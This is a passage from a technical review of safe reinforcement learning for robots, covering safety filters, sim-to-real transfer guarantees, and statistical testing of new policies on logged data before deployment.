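The warehouse robot collects only about 3.5 out of a possible 100, so a loss of 5.8 would exceed its entire reward, even though it is only about 6 per cent of the range. The quadrotor in the 2024 experiment lost 5,000 units of reward for every step outside its region, which makes R, and therefore the bound, very large. The results still followed the predicted trend. Raising the controller's gain from 1 to 60, which lowers α from about 0.95 to 0.05, brought the quadrotor to its target faster and reduced the loss of reward.

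The reward theorem compares a policy's reward on the full system with the same policy's reward on the model. The cascade makes it easy to extend this to a comparison with B, the reward of the best safe policy on the full system. On the model, the drone can take any permitted tilt at once, so it can copy every flight the full drone can make. If both problems have the same cost limit and the reward depends only on quantities in the model, the best reward on the model is therefore at least B. A policy that is optimal on the model then earns at least B minus the transfer loss on the full system.

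For this design, a near-optimal reward and a small excess risk follow from the same assumptions. SPiDR needed an extra term to account for the good policies that its penalty rules out. This design doesn't need that term because the simplified model's only error is that it makes the drone more agile than it is. Lowering δ to make up for the loss of safety brings the term back.

### The largest safe set and the perfect filter

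A tracking controller carries out commands whether or not they are dangerous, so a safety filter checks each command first. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving straight at a shelf and needs 30 centimetres to stop. At 20 centimetres it has not yet hit the shelf, but no command can prevent the collision, so the filter has to act while the robot is still at least 30 centimetres away.

Oh and colleagues start from a set of failure states, such as the states where the robot touches a shelf. They define Ω* as the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. The robot at 20 centimetres is outside Ω*, although it has not failed. In a state inside Ω*, an action is safe if every state it could lead to next is also in Ω*.

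A perfect filter φ receives the state s and the proposed action a, and returns the action that the robot will execute. It meets two conditions:

- The returned action is always safe.
- If the proposed action is safe, the filter returns it unchanged.

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. The theorem holds whether the filter brakes, swerves or picks at random from a fixed list.

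The filtered problem is the original task with the filter counted as part of the environment. If the policy proposes full speed and the filter brakes instead, the agent receives the reward and next state that result from braking. It needs no other information about the filter.

### Why training under the filter reaches the best safe reward

Theorem 1 of Oh and colleagues has three parts, on safety, convergence and reward. It assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every run starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time.

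**Safety.** The robot never leaves Ω* during training, because it starts there and every action it executes keeps it there. This holds for any learning algorithm, even one that proposes actions at random.

With the filter in place, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. An algorithm that provably converges on every such process also converges here, as long as its usual conditions on step sizes and exploration still hold.

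If a policy earns within ε of the highest possible reward in the filtered problem, then the policy and filter together never fail, and they earn within ε of what the best policy that never fails would earn.

The proof of the third part compares two equations. Let V(s) be the highest expected discounted reward that an agent can obtain from state s in the filtered problem. It satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)] }

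where s′ is the next state after the robot executes φ(s, a). As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. If the robot can propose speeds of 0, 1 and 2, and the filter turns 2 into 1, the maximum is over the values of 0, 1 and 1 again. That equals the maximum over 0 and 1. The equation is therefore the same as

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] }

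which describes the best policy that never fails. Because γ is below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two problems have the same best reward.

Learning with a perfect filter gives a full performance guarantee of the form J(π) ≥ B − ε, alongside a safety guarantee with probability one. It needs no slack because the filter already encodes what is safe, whereas the learner that Vaswani and colleagues studied has to discover this from samples. The difficulty shifts to computing the filter.

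### Safety Gymnasium

The experiments used a simulated car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the car drives to a fixed point while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The car's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to calculate Ω* exactly, so Oh and colleagues approximated the filter in two ways.

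Both filters rely on a learned fallback policy that tries to avoid failure. The value-based filter also learns a score for how safe a state is, and it hands control to the fallback when the score is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and permits the action only if the simulated car stops safely. If it later rejects an action, the car can still follow the fallback steps simulated for the previous action, so it stays safe as long as the simulation is accurate.

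The researchers trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, with each filter and compared it with two baselines, constrained policy optimization and soft actor-critic without a filter. For the unfiltered baseline, a violation ended the episode. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| | Goal | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, rollout-based filter | 0 in 500,000 steps | 0 in 750,000 steps |
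| Violations, value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either baseline | Some, but fewer than either baseline |
| Most violations | Constrained policy optimization | Soft actor-critic without a filter |
| Final reward with the rollout-based filter | About the same as the baselines | Higher than both baselines |

On Goal, constrained policy optimization caught up in reward only when trained beyond the common budget. On Circle, the rollout-based filter also sped up learning. An unfiltered car driving fast near the circle often hits the wall, and the filter prevents those wasted attempts.

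The zero violation counts are good evidence for the first part of the theorem, but they cover only the period when the car was learning its task. They exclude violations during the fallback policy's earlier training, which took two million steps, 20 times the number allotted to Goal. An engineer could train the fallback policy in a simulator, but the simulator's errors would then carry over to the filter.

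The evidence for the third part is weaker. The rollout-based filter prevents failures but does not meet the definition of a perfect filter, because it rejects a safe action whenever the learned fallback fails to find the escape. The experiments show that the filter does no worse than two common methods, but they cannot show that it reaches B, because the best safe reward on these tasks is unknown.

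### When the learner stalls

By the theorem, an algorithm achieves the best safe reward if it finds a near-optimal policy in the filtered problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) show why a filter can make that policy hard to find. They study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They confirm that the best achievable reward is the same whether the designer treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy.

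A filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one can stall learning, because many unsafe actions share the same nearest safe action. Suppose steering commands up to 0.2 are safe, the best command is 0, and the policy proposes 0.8. The filter executes 0.2, as it would if the policy proposed 0.7 or 0.9. Small changes to the proposal therefore don't affect the reward, so a gradient-based algorithm has no gradient to follow. In a quadrotor example, the policy still proposed an unsafe action after 50 updates, and the filtered action was not the best safe one.

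Reward estimates are never perfect in practice, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that the errors can help the policy get unstuck. The usual remedy is to penalize the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the steering example, the penalty pushes the proposal from 0.8 towards 0.2, where the ordinary reward guides learning. The penalty also changes the objective, so the theorem no longer applies as stated.

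Its effect varied across the four tasks. With the A2C algorithm, it clearly improved the reward for balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, helped a little in managing a building's energy use, and slightly reduced the reward in navigation. The shortest safe path in the navigation task runs close to obstacles, so a policy that tries to avoid interventions can lose reward. With a different algorithm on the pendulum, a large penalty weight made the result much worse. Filtered training therefore requires some of the tuning that constraints were meant to remove.

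### Is the trade-off inherent?

Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent". This is true under their assumptions, but their theorem measures reward against the best *safe* policy. They prove that the filter causes no loss of reward beyond what safety requires. If the fastest route through the warehouse scrapes a shelf, every safe policy still earns less than the best unconstrained one, and the filter cannot change that.

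Requiring safety with certainty can greatly reduce performance. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of skidding into a shelf whenever it moves. No policy that moves the robot is then safe with certainty, so the best safe policy is to stay parked. B is 0, and filtered training reaches that policy exactly. A constraint that tolerates a tiny probability of failure would let the robot work. The researchers address this problem by assuming a limit on disturbances, as with the gusts.

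An over-cautious filter can also reduce reward. Suppose the robot can reach a marked spot every 25 steps through a narrow gap between two shelves, or every 40 steps by driving around them. The gap is safe, but a filter with a wider margin blocks it. At γ = 0.99, the robot's reward drops from about 3.5 to 2.0. More training cannot recover the difference, because training now provably leads to the best reward among the actions that the filter allows. If the filter also blocks the detour, the robot stays where it is and earns nothing. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that an overly restrictive safe set can limit performance, so their definition requires the largest one.

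A wrong model can be dangerous instead. In the earlier example, the robot needed 30 centimetres to brake in the simulator and 40 on the real floor. A filter that is perfect in the simulator lets the robot drive at full speed until it is 30 centimetres from the shelf. On the real floor, the robot then hits the shelf at half its original speed, because the square of its speed falls steadily with distance and a quarter of that square is left after 30 of the 40 centimetres. Worn brakes or a wet floor would make a filter fail in the same way, even if it was correct when the engineer installed it.

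Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. A least restrictive filter has no margin by definition, and a policy that maximises reward will often operate at the limit of what the filter allows. Adding a margin for model error makes the filter over-cautious wherever the model was right. The engineer faces the same choice with SPiDR's penalty.

*Dyna-SAuR*, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), aims to make the margin depend on the model's uncertainty. It learns a filter from a model that estimates this uncertainty. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step inside a set of safe states and actions. Leaving the set ends the run and incurs a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), equal to the maximum discounted return from staying inside. A further penalty on the size of the filter's corrections discourages needless interventions. The filter becomes less conservative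 as the model improves.

If the filter is correct for the real robot, the theorem's safety guarantee holds for every policy behind it, including one trained in a poor simulator. The reward guarantee does not transfer from the simulator, because a policy that is near-optimal there may be far from optimal on the real floor. The filter also has to stay on after training, because a policy trained behind it may constantly propose unsafe actions, since the filter always corrected them.

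For imperfect filters, Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with "the most permissive safety filter that is available". They cite the value-based filter, which has no formal guarantee but reduced violations and matched the baselines' reward. The advice is sensible for filters that do prevent failures, but risky for approximate ones, which can also be permissive because they let through actions that lead to a collision. The researchers chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several on each task and keeping the one with the highest reward and fewest violations. To tune the threshold this way on a real robot, an engineer would have to run the robot at each setting and count its collisions.

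## What a zero-shot claim covers, and what trials add

For zero-shot safety, As and colleagues require the policy to stay within budget in the real environment from the first run. They tested SPiDR against this strict standard on the remote-controlled race car and the four-legged Go1. They write in their conference abstract that SPiDR ensures safety "while maintaining strong performance", although the evidence for strong performance is only experimental.

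### What the simulator and reality must share

The theorem holds when only the dynamics differ between the simulator and the real environment, so the states, actions, cost function and distribution of starting states must be the same in both. Any of these four can change once the robot is in use.

The theorem assumes that the real robot knows its state exactly, because the policy chooses its actions from the state. On the race car, a motion-capture system measured position and orientation, and the researchers estimated velocity by filtering those measurements, which adds some delay.

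Some sensor errors also hide the violations they cause. Suppose a joint can turn 40 degrees either way and a cost applies from 30 degrees. If the encoder, the sensor that measures the joint's angle, reads 5 degrees low, a policy that holds the reading at 28 degrees holds the real joint at 33. The policy incurs a cost at every step, but the recorded cost is zero because it is calculated from the same encoder's reading.

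An engineer can make the proof cover such errors by including the sensor reading in the state. The policy then uses only the reading, the cost depends only on the true angle, and the sensor's behaviour becomes part of the dynamics, which the proof allows to differ between systems. The simulators must then randomize the sensor's behaviour too. Mestres and colleagues added random errors to a humanoid robot's simulated joint encoders and randomized the delay of commands to a drone.

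Starting states matter because the budget applies to an average over them. Suppose 90% of the warehouse robot's runs start in the main aisle, with an expected cost of 0.5, and the rest start in the loading bay, with an expected cost of 5.5. The average is 1, which meets the budget. If the warehouse later starts half of all runs in the bay, the average rises to 3, even though the robot, the floor and the policy haven't changed.

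If no starting state becomes more than k times as likely as it was in training, the expected cost is at most k times the budget, because costs are never negative. Here k is 5. If the robot starts somewhere it never started in training, no finite k exists and the guarantee does not limit the expected cost.

New users and new tasks usually reach the policy through its inputs. The Go1 followed commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. As and colleagues drew these commands at random, with speeds of up to 0.45 metres per second forward or backward. They held each command for 1,000 steps, reversed it with some noise for another 1,000, and then drew a new one. A user who asks for twice that speed, or only for sharp turns, changes the distribution of commands over which the cost is averaged. Changing only the reward does not affect the safety claim, because the cost of a fixed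 policy does not depend on the reward.

Conditions such as a wet floor or a worn motor change p*. The theorem is stated for one fixed p*, but its proof replaces real steps with simulated ones one at a time, so this argument would also work for dynamics that drift, provided the same error limits hold at every step. The guarantee no longer holds when the change makes the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones by more than the penalty allows for.

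### The cost function fixes the promise

On the Go1, the cost is 1 at every step in which at least one joint is in the outer quarter of its range, and 0 otherwise. As and colleagues chose this cost because excessive joint motion can make the legs hit each other, which can lead to a fall or serious damage. They also chose it because the real robot measures joint positions reliably, while other quantities would need indirect estimates.

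These are sensible reasons, but the resulting guarantee only limits how often joints come near the ends of their range, not how often the robot falls or causes injuries. A Go1 that falls and lies still with its joints in mid-range incurs no further cost, while one that walks all day with too long a stride may exceed the budget without falling.

The race car's cost is closer to the harm it represents. The car has to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles, which As and colleagues made from tyres. At each step within an obstacle's radius, the cost is the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadruples the cost. Leaving the arena adds a cost of 1 per step, and nothing else has a cost.

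Mestres and colleagues gave their walking humanoid a constraint more directly related to falling. Its base must stay at least 0.67 metres above the ground, its lean must stay within set limits, and its centre of pressure must remain between its feet. A robot that meets these conditions at every step has not fallen. But a real robot has to estimate its height and lean, which is harder than reading a joint angle.

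To limit falls on the Go1, an engineer could add a second cost, 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, with its own small budget. But a fall is abrupt, so this cost would fit poorly with the theorem's Lipschitz assumption.

### What "zero-shot" leaves room for

The agent does not interact with the real environment during training, but the engineer does, and uses what they learn to build the simulator and choose the parameter ranges and the penalty weight λ.

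As and colleagues defend their assumption that the simulator's error is finite by noting that others have already transferred policies from similar simulators to several real robots. That is reasonable evidence. The engineer also has to choose the parameter ranges. For the race car, As and colleagues varied the throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive, between 0.4 and 0.6.

Widening the ranges cannot fully replace such knowledge. In simulated tests with plain domain randomization, As and colleagues widened the throttle range in stages to 0.1–0.9, and the car still broke its constraint. The training simulators left out tyre forces, which no throttle setting can make up for.

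Real-world data enter most directly through λ. As and colleagues describe the procedure they used on both robots:

1. In simulation, measure the typical size of υ, the disagreement among the simulators.
2. Choose a range of values for λ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost itself.
3. On the real system, test the largest λ first, then lower it step by step until the real cost is close to the budget.

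The third step can still fit the term "zero-shot", according to As and colleagues, because the first deployment is already safe if the initial λ is large enough. They say an engineer who knows how accurate the simulator is can ensure this. Later data are then used only to improve reward.

The defence works for the first deployment only if λ is large enough. Nobody can calculate that value, so the guarantee depends on the engineer's judgement. A λ that worked on one robot is little help in choosing one for the next, because υ is measured in squared units of the state. As and colleagues needed 45 for the race car but only 0.6 for balancing a simulated pole on a cart. The cart-pole result is encouraging because 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every range of motor strength they tried, though it reduced the reward somewhat.

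The defence is weaker for later deployments. Each lower λ produces a new policy, and the engineer finds out whether it is safe by running it. The procedure gains reward by using up slack and stops near the budget, where measurement error matters most. If a policy's true cost is one standard error above the budget, its measured cost will still fall within the budget about one time in six. An engineer who tests several such policies is more likely to accept one. The final policy needs fresh trials because selecting it on its earlier results favours policies that got lucky.

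A better description of the whole procedure is "safe from the first run if the initial λ is large enough, then tuned on the real robot". This is still useful. An operator who cannot accept any tuning on the real robot should keep the initial λ and accept whatever reward it gives.

Other researchers use "zero-shot" without claiming a guarantee for the real machine. Mestres and colleagues report zero-shot transfer to a Unitree G1 humanoid, which walked, squatted and crawled, and to a Crazyflie drone, which flew between changing targets while avoiding moving obstacles. Their safety theorem covers training, which took place in a simulator, and has no term for a sim-to-real gap.

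They relied on randomized friction, disturbances and sensor errors to make the transfer work. The main text describes the hardware results as successful but does not give the number of trials or violations. The deployments show that constrained training can produce policies that work on robots that are difficult to control, but not how often those policies fail.

### Gaps that researchers design

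On six tasks, As and colleagues also tested SPiDR with a second simulator in place of the real world. Researchers can run thousands of such trials without breaking anything, but they also choose how much the two simulators differ.

In most of the tasks, As and colleagues held some physical parameter constant in training and changed it at test time. For example, they varied the pole length in a cart-pole task and made a four-legged robot run on more slippery ground. SPiDR stayed within budget on all six tasks, while plain domain randomization and training in a single simulator both exceeded it on all six.

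These tests also provide an estimate of B, the best safe reward, which the real trials cannot. The researchers scored each policy's reward against the optimal performance in the test simulator. They describe SPiDR as competitive with that optimum on four tasks: a walking humanoid, a two-legged walker, the running four-legged robot and the race car. This is the best evidence so far that the penalty need not reduce reward much, at least for gaps of this size.

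Some of the gaps were small. In PointGoal2, where a robot has to reach a goal among hazards, the test robots were at most 5% heavier than those in training, and other parameters varied more. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, ran the same task with much larger gaps. Their most extreme test robots had between 0.4 and 2 times the normal mass. The cost limit was 10:

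| Method | Reward in the test environments | Cost in the test environments |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng's method | 49.6 ± 8.5 | 8.9 ± 0.9 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 ± 4.1 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 12.9 ± 9.3 | 24.1 ± 2.6 |
| Training in a single simulator | 91.4 ± 7.3 | 29.6 ± 3.7 |
| Plain domain randomization | 83.2 ± 10.8 | 35.9 ± 5.5 |

SPiDR's average cost was 1.2 over the limit, which is less than the reported spread, so the result doesn't establish whether SPiDR satisfies the constraint here. It was still far safer than plain domain randomization. Han and Feng were testing a rival method, and a larger λ might have lowered SPiDR's cost. It might also have made the policy more conservative, and they report that SPiDR's agent already sometimes stopped completely to avoid cost.

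### A policy that adapts after transfer

Han and Feng's own method addresses the problem of a penalty that doesn't change as the robot learns about its surroundings. During training, a neural network called an encoder learns to summarise recent experience in a short list of numbers, z, that describes the robot's environment. The policy receives z along with the state, so the robot can brake earlier on floors that seem slippery than on floors that seem grippy.

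The method also adjusts how cautiously the robot acts. It predicts a distribution of future costs, and a risk level η, between 0 and 1, determines which part of that distribution is used to judge an action. At η = 0.9, the method uses the average of the worst 10% of predicted costs, and at η near 0 it uses something close to the average of all of them. If the policy's preferred action looks too costly, the method moves it towards a safer one with a few small corrections, which take about four milliseconds. The robot starts with a high η, when it has little information about its environment, and lowers η without retraining as its estimate of z improves.

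The safety bound for the version without extra caution is

expected cost ≤ d + L_z · ε(N)

where ε(N) is the expected error in z after N observed transitions, and L_z limits how much an error in z can change the cost. If L_z is 4 and the error is 0.5, the cost may exceed the budget by 2. The cautious version is safe if its caution lowers the expected cost by at least that amount.

This bound leaves out much of the sim-to-real gap. Its proof assumes that the policy would be within budget if it knew the correct z, which requires the real environment to be one that domain randomization could have produced. The bound therefore covers only the effect of mistaking one such environment for another. The theorem that guarantees a safe η also applies only after a minimum number of real transitions, so it does not cover the first moments after transfer.

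The quantities in the condition also come from simulation. Han and Feng estimate the errors and the benefit of caution across many simulated environments, and in practice they use the medians. The median error is too low for half of the environments, so it is a weak basis for a safety margin.

The experimental results look stronger than the theoretical guarantee, although all the deployments were simulated. In PointGoal2, the cost stayed below the limit from the start, while the version without extra caution began above it and came down as its estimate improved. In a driving task, the cars' brakes had 0.5 to 1 times their normal strength in training and 0.2 to 0.5 times in testing. The average test cost was 16.8 against a limit of 20, even though the test cars were mostly outside the range that the theorem assumes.

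Each test environment also stayed the same throughout deployment. Han and Feng leave changing conditions, such as a dry road that turns icy, to future work, and their method could handle them badly. If the estimate of z gives equal weight to 990 transitions on dry road and 10 on ice, it has moved only about 1% of the way towards the correct value for ice. The car would also be at its least cautious, because it would have lowered η while the road was dry. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for sudden changes.

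### Trials on the two robots

As and colleagues trained five policies per method, each with a different random seed. They ran each policy five times on the race car or ten times on the Go1.

| Method | Race car | Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | Within budget | Within budget; completed every trial without falling |
| Plain domain randomization | Far over budget | Far over budget |
| Tightened simulated budget | Over budget | Not reported |
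| RAMU, a robust method for safe reinforcement learning | Not reported | Followed commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest |

Lowering the simulated budget to 7.5, and then to 0, reduced the car's real cost but did not bring it within the limit. On the Go1, the researchers repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm, PPO. SPiDR again stayed within budget on the real robot, while plain domain randomization did so only in simulation.

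The trials also measured reward. On the race car, SPiDR earned more than plain domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the transfer. Caution therefore did not reduce reward much on either task, but the result could be different on a task that rewards speed more directly.

The comparison with RAMU is uneven. As and colleagues tuned SPiDR's λ on the real robot but left RAMU at its default settings. They suspect that RAMU fell mainly because it trained in a single simulator, and they note that it might transfer better with domain randomization, which they did not try with RAMU.

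Still, the difference is too large to attribute to luck. All five SPiDR policies succeeded every time. The five RAMU policies averaged a 12% success rate, so their rates add up to 60% and none of them can have reached 100%. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of all five SPiDR policies outperforming all five RAMU policies would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%.

### What five or ten trials can establish

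Showing that one method beats another takes far fewer trials than showing that a method is safe. Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For an average cost, the calculation is different. If the total cost of a trial always lies between 0 and R, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin to add to the measured average:

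margin = R · √(ln 20 / (2n))

With 95% confidence, the true expected cost is no higher than the measured average plus this margin. Mestres and colleagues use a two-sided version of the inequality to decide how many simulated runs to use for each training update.

| Independent trials | Upper limit on failure rate after no failures | Margin on average cost, as a share of R |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
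| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 17% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

A robot that fails one time in four could therefore still pass ten trials in a row. Now suppose a trial has 1,000 steps that cost 0 or 1 each, and the budget is 25. With ten trials, the margin is 387, so even a measured average of 0 could not show that the policy is within budget.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it ignores how much the costs vary. If all ten trials cost exactly 0, the failure-rate formula also applies to the average, and the limit drops from 387 to 259. About 120 such trials would lower it to the budget of 25. Methods that use the observed spread can give a lower limit than Hoeffding's when costs are steady, but no method can rule out rare, very costly episodes that the trials missed. A policy that costs 0 in 95% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest has an average cost of 50, twice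 the budget, yet it has a 60% chance of costing 0 in all ten trials.

If each of SPiDR's five Go1 policies was run ten times, they completed 50 trials without a fall. If those trials were independent, the upper limit on the fall rate would be 5.8%. They are not independent, because ten trials of one policy share any flaw in that policy, and all the policies faced the same sequences of commands. Suppose one training run in three produces a policy that falls often. Five training runs would all avoid producing one 13% of the time, and more trials of the five good policies would not reveal the problem. Only the five training runs count as trials when estimating how often SPiDR's training produces a bad policy, so the upper limit on that rate is 45%.

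An operator who will use only one policy doesn't need to know how policies trained from other seeds perform. The operator can run every trial on that policy, in the building where it will work, with the commands its users will give.

Unlike the theorem, such trials need no Lipschitz constant, no limit on the simulator's error and no guess at λ. They test the real sensors, delays and motors together, and they can record falls and reward as well as cost. They also check conclusions that follow from the theorem only under its assumptions. The number of runs and the conditions on the day limit what trials can show, so 300 clean runs on a dry floor provide little evidence about a wet one.

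For rare and serious failures, the main obstacle is the number of trials required. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 300 days at ten a day. Changing λ produces a new policy, so the count must start again. The trials are also dangerous. A policy that fails once in a hundred runs will fail about three times on average in a 300-trial test. Tangri and Calliess object to such testing because it exposes the real environment to a policy whose safety is in doubt.

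## Testing a policy on real data before it acts

An operator can avoid the danger of live trials by using logs from an older policy that is already doing the job. If a warehouse's robots have driven for months under a slow but acceptable policy, their logs record contacts and other data from the real floor and shelves. The operator can use these logs to compute an upper bound on the new policy's cost before it controls any robot.

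### Refusing to return a policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned this idea into a procedure called HCPI, which concerns reward rather than cost. The user picks an error rate δ and a baseline, usually the estimated reward of the policy already in use. The probability that HCPI returns a policy whose expected reward is below the baseline must be at most δ.

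HCPI uses a fifth of the recorded runs to search for one promising candidate policy. It then uses the other four-fifths to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's reward. If the bound reaches the baseline, HCPI returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

The split matters because a search over thousands of policies will find some that look good on the recorded runs by luck. Testing even two candidates, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, can raise the chance that at least one wrongly passes to 10%.

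The confidence bound comes from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). It is exact, but it needs many runs to be close to the measured average. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the estimates from single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the method caps each estimate at 2. With δ = 0.05, the exact bound is 0.26 below the measured average after 100 test runs and 0.046 below it after 900. A t-test subtracts only 0.050 and 0.016, but it assumes that the average is normally distributed. In a standard control task, the method with the exact bound never changed the policy when it had 50 runs, but could improve it with 900.

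In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to any harm that a user can measure. The user supplies a function g that is positive when the result is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

P( g(returned policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the data. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. HCPI is the special case in which the harm is a drop in reward.

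Their example is a policy that sets insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The harm to avoid is an increase in low blood sugar compared with the current treatment. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that caused such an increase, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

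This limit is relative to the current treatment, so if that treatment already causes too much low blood sugar, the guarantee allows the problem to continue. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also requires a new policy to be no less safe than the one in use, and checks this with a t-test on recorded runs. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, instead tests each new policy against a fixed budget d.

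### Reweighting old recordings

Dejavu uses recordings of the old policy to estimate what would happen under the new one, giving more weight to runs that the new policy is more likely to produce.

Suppose the robot takes two corners in each run, either fast or slowly. The old policy takes each corner fast with probability 0.5, and the new policy does so with probability 0.6. On the real floor, every fast corner ends in a shelf contact, which costs 1. The importance weight of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so it is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for a fast corner and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for a slow one. Dejavu multiplies the cost at each step by the product of all the weights up to that step. Without discounting, the four equally common runs give:

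| Recorded run | Weight at first corner | Weight at second corner | Actual cost | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2 | 2.64 |
| Fast, slow | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Slow, fast | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Slow, slow | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The actual costs average 1, which is the old policy's expected cost. The weighted costs average 1.2, which is the new policy's expected cost (0.6 + 0.6), even though the new policy has never controlled the robot.

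The calculation uses no model of the floor, so an error in the simulator cannot bias the estimate. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the floor's responses to them. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel in the ratio.

Long runs are harder because the weight accumulates. After twenty fast corners in a row it is 38, and a few such runs can dominate the average. The confidence bound also needs a known maximum for the weighted cost. Dejavu therefore caps the accumulated weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments. With γ = 0.99, costs of up to 1 per step and runs of 1,000 steps, this limits the weighted cost of a run to about 272.

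Capping the weights can only lower the cost estimate, which could make an unsafe policy look safe, so the proof assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. Tangri and Calliess suggest checking this with the "retained mass", the average weight after capping, which is 1 if the assumption holds. In their three experiments it averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98, so the assumption failed in all three. If the retained mass were 0.80 at every step, their formula would allow the estimate to be too low by up to 20 units of cost, in a task with a limit of 5. The true error was probably far smaller, because the formula assumes that every step the cap affects has the maximum cost, but the theorem still does not strictly cover these experiments.

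A new policy may also take actions that the old one never takes. Suppose the old policy takes every corner slowly and the new one takes every corner fast. Every recorded run then has a weight of 0, so the estimated cost is 0 and the cap never applies. The cap therefore doesn't rule this problem out, although Tangri and Calliess treat it as doing so. The theorem also needs the assumption that the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one might take. Policies with normally distributed actions, like those in two of the experiments, meet this assumption. The problem would also be visible in the retained mass, which would be 0 here.

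To keep the weights close to 1, Tangri and Calliess penalise the new policy during training for moving away from the old one. Large improvements therefore require a series of small updates.

### A bound that holds whenever the test stops

Dejavu turns the weighted costs into a confidence bound by means of an imaginary gambler who bets that the new policy is within budget. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. After each recorded run, the capital is multiplied by

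1 + λ(m − Y)

where Y is the run's weighted cost divided by its maximum, m is the limit divided by the same maximum, and λ is a stake that the gambler sets before seeing the run. A cheap run increases the capital and an expensive one reduces it.

If the new policy's true cost is at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair, so the capital does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. Reaching 1/α is therefore strong evidence that the policy's true cost is below the limit. For α = 0.01875, this threshold is about 53.

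Tangri and Calliess express the same rule as an upper confidence bound Uₙ on the average weighted cost after n runs. Dejavu promotes the new policy, meaning that it replaces the old one, as soon as

Uₙ + γᴴ·c_max / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The second term allows for costs after step H, where the recording ends, and c_max is the highest possible cost of a step.

The engineer can check the rule after every batch of runs and stop when it passes, because Ville's inequality covers all stopping times at once. An ordinary 95% bound assumes a number of runs fixed in advance, so someone who keeps checking it and stops at the first good result can accept unsafe policies much more than 5% of the time.

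Dejavu rejects the new policy if it has not passed within a set number of runs, or earlier if it seems unlikely to pass based on the data. Rejecting a policy early may discard a good one, but it does not weaken the safety guarantee.

### How many recordings the test needs

The number of runs depends mainly on the slack s, the amount by which the new policy's weighted cost is below the limit on average. Let σ be the standard deviation of the weighted cost, let Γ be its maximum minus the limit, and let κ = (maximum + Γ)/(2Γ). If the cost after step H is negligible, Proposition 6.1 of Tangri and Calliess gives these bounds on the expected number of runs before promotion:

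at least 2·ln(1/α) · max{ (1 + σ²/s²)/κ, Γ/s }

at most 4·(ln(1/α) + ln κ) · max{ 1 + σ²/s², Γ/s }

With a maximum of 100, a limit of 25, a standard deviation of 10 and α = 0.01875, Γ is 75 and κ is about 1.17.

| New policy's expected cost | Slack | Lower bound on runs | Upper bound on runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 120 | 250 |
| 24 | 1 | 690 | 1,670 |
| 24.5 | 0.5 | 2,730 | 6,630 |

With a slack of 5, the size of the range determines how many runs the test needs. Dejavu limits the stake so that one terrible run cannot take more than half the capital. This limits λ to at most 2/3, so a run with a weighted cost of 20 increases the capital by at most 3.3%. Even if every run cost exactly 20, the gambler would need 122 runs. With a slack of 1 or less, noise matters more, and halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

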